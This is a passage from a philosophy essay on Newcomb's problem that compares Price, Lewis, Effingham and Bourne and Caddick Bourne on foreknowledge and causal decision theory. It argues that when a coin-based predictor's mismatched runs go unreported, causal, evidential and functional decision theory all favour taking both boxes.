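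Price then changes the case to resemble Newcomb's problem. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails tomorrow and nothing if heads, and the agent may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. Satan says the coin lands tails in 99% of future cases in which people take one box, and heads in 99% of those in which they take both. Price thinks the agent should use this information too, and take one box.

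Price is arguing against Lewis, who held that a rational person's confidence in an outcome should normally equal its objective chance. Lewis called this the Principal Principle and allowed an exception for information from the future, such as a crystal ball might give. Price argues that if this exception lets a gambler bet on tails in the first case, it is hard to see why Lewis should ignore the same kind of information in the second case and take both boxes.

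Price's solution is to revise the idea of causation. On his view, B depends causally on A if an expert who bases decisions on the evidence would treat A as relevant to B when deciding whether to bring A about. Taking one box then does make tails more likely in Satan's version of the game, so causal and evidential reasoning agree. Price says that his proposal supports taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, but agrees with CDT in more realistic ones.

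The discarding program differs from Price's supernatural cases, although in both a fair coin determines the box's contents and the reported cases show a correlation between coin and choice. Satan describes all the future cases, while the counted runs leave out every mismatch. If Satan's list also left out the mismatches, an expert who knew this would treat the coin and the choice as unrelated, and Price's account would then recommend taking both boxes.

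Lewis was less certain about foreknowledge than Price's argument suggests. In a 1982 letter, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote, he considered a soldier who can spend everything he has on armour before a battle. In a later version, a knight has a 99% chance of surviving with the armour and a 50% chance without it. He then learns from a reliable crystal ball that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational, because there were excellent reasons on both sides.

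The counted runs are like a list of survivors, which would be much less useful to the knight than a crystal ball. Suppose that 1,000 knights fight and half of them buy armour. About 495 of those with armour survive, and about 250 of those without. Everyone on the list lived, with or without armour, and those who didn't buy it are richer. A reader who saw only the list might decide that armour is a waste of money, although it nearly doubled a knight's chance of being on the list.

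The philosopher Nikk Effingham argues that news from the future can change what CDT recommends. In one of his examples, a woman about to join an archaeological dig reads in a newspaper from the future that a person with one thumb will find a valuable statue. She wants the statue more than her thumb, everybody else seems to have two thumbs, and she is holding hedge clippers. Effingham thinks she should cut off her thumb.

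Effingham supports this with the example of a bet on whether a time traveller will kill his own grandfather in 1930. Nobody should bet that the traveller will succeed, however healthy and determined he is, because success is impossible. Effingham concludes that when we consider what would happen if somebody did something, we should treat any possible outcome, however unlikely, as closer to reality than an impossible one. He thinks that finding the statue can therefore depend causally on cutting off the thumb.

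Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that it establishes only half of what he needs. If the finder has one thumb, then somebody who keeps both thumbs won't find the statue. But it doesn't follow that she would find it if she cut one off, since another person with one thumb might find it instead. Arguments from the counted runs have the same gap. No counted two-boxer found the million, but it doesn't follow that an agent would find it by taking one box.

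Bourne and Caddick Bourne also defend two-boxing in a case that seems much worse for it, in which the predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent takes. Someone who decides to take both boxes can then get the million only by accident, for example if she trips and grabs just one. They think a follower of CDT could still reasonably try to take both, because at least she wouldn't have given up the $1,000 deliberately. But they accept that CDT doesn't require this, since she could instead focus on the fact that taking both boxes causes the opaque one to be empty. That seems the better way to apply CDT, because in this case the choice does influence what is in the box.

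Their broader view is that Newcomb problems cannot show which decision theory is correct. They compare a two-boxer to someone who ignores a superstitious friend, walks under a ladder and immediately falls. The fall makes walking under the ladder look absurd, but the decision was still rational. One-boxers can look absurd too, because they turn down $1,000.

This seems a good description of the deadlock over a skilled predictor. But if the predictor is a coin whose mistakes go unreported, there is no deadlock, because EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes. Like the person who walked under the ladder, the counted two-boxers chose well and were unlucky.
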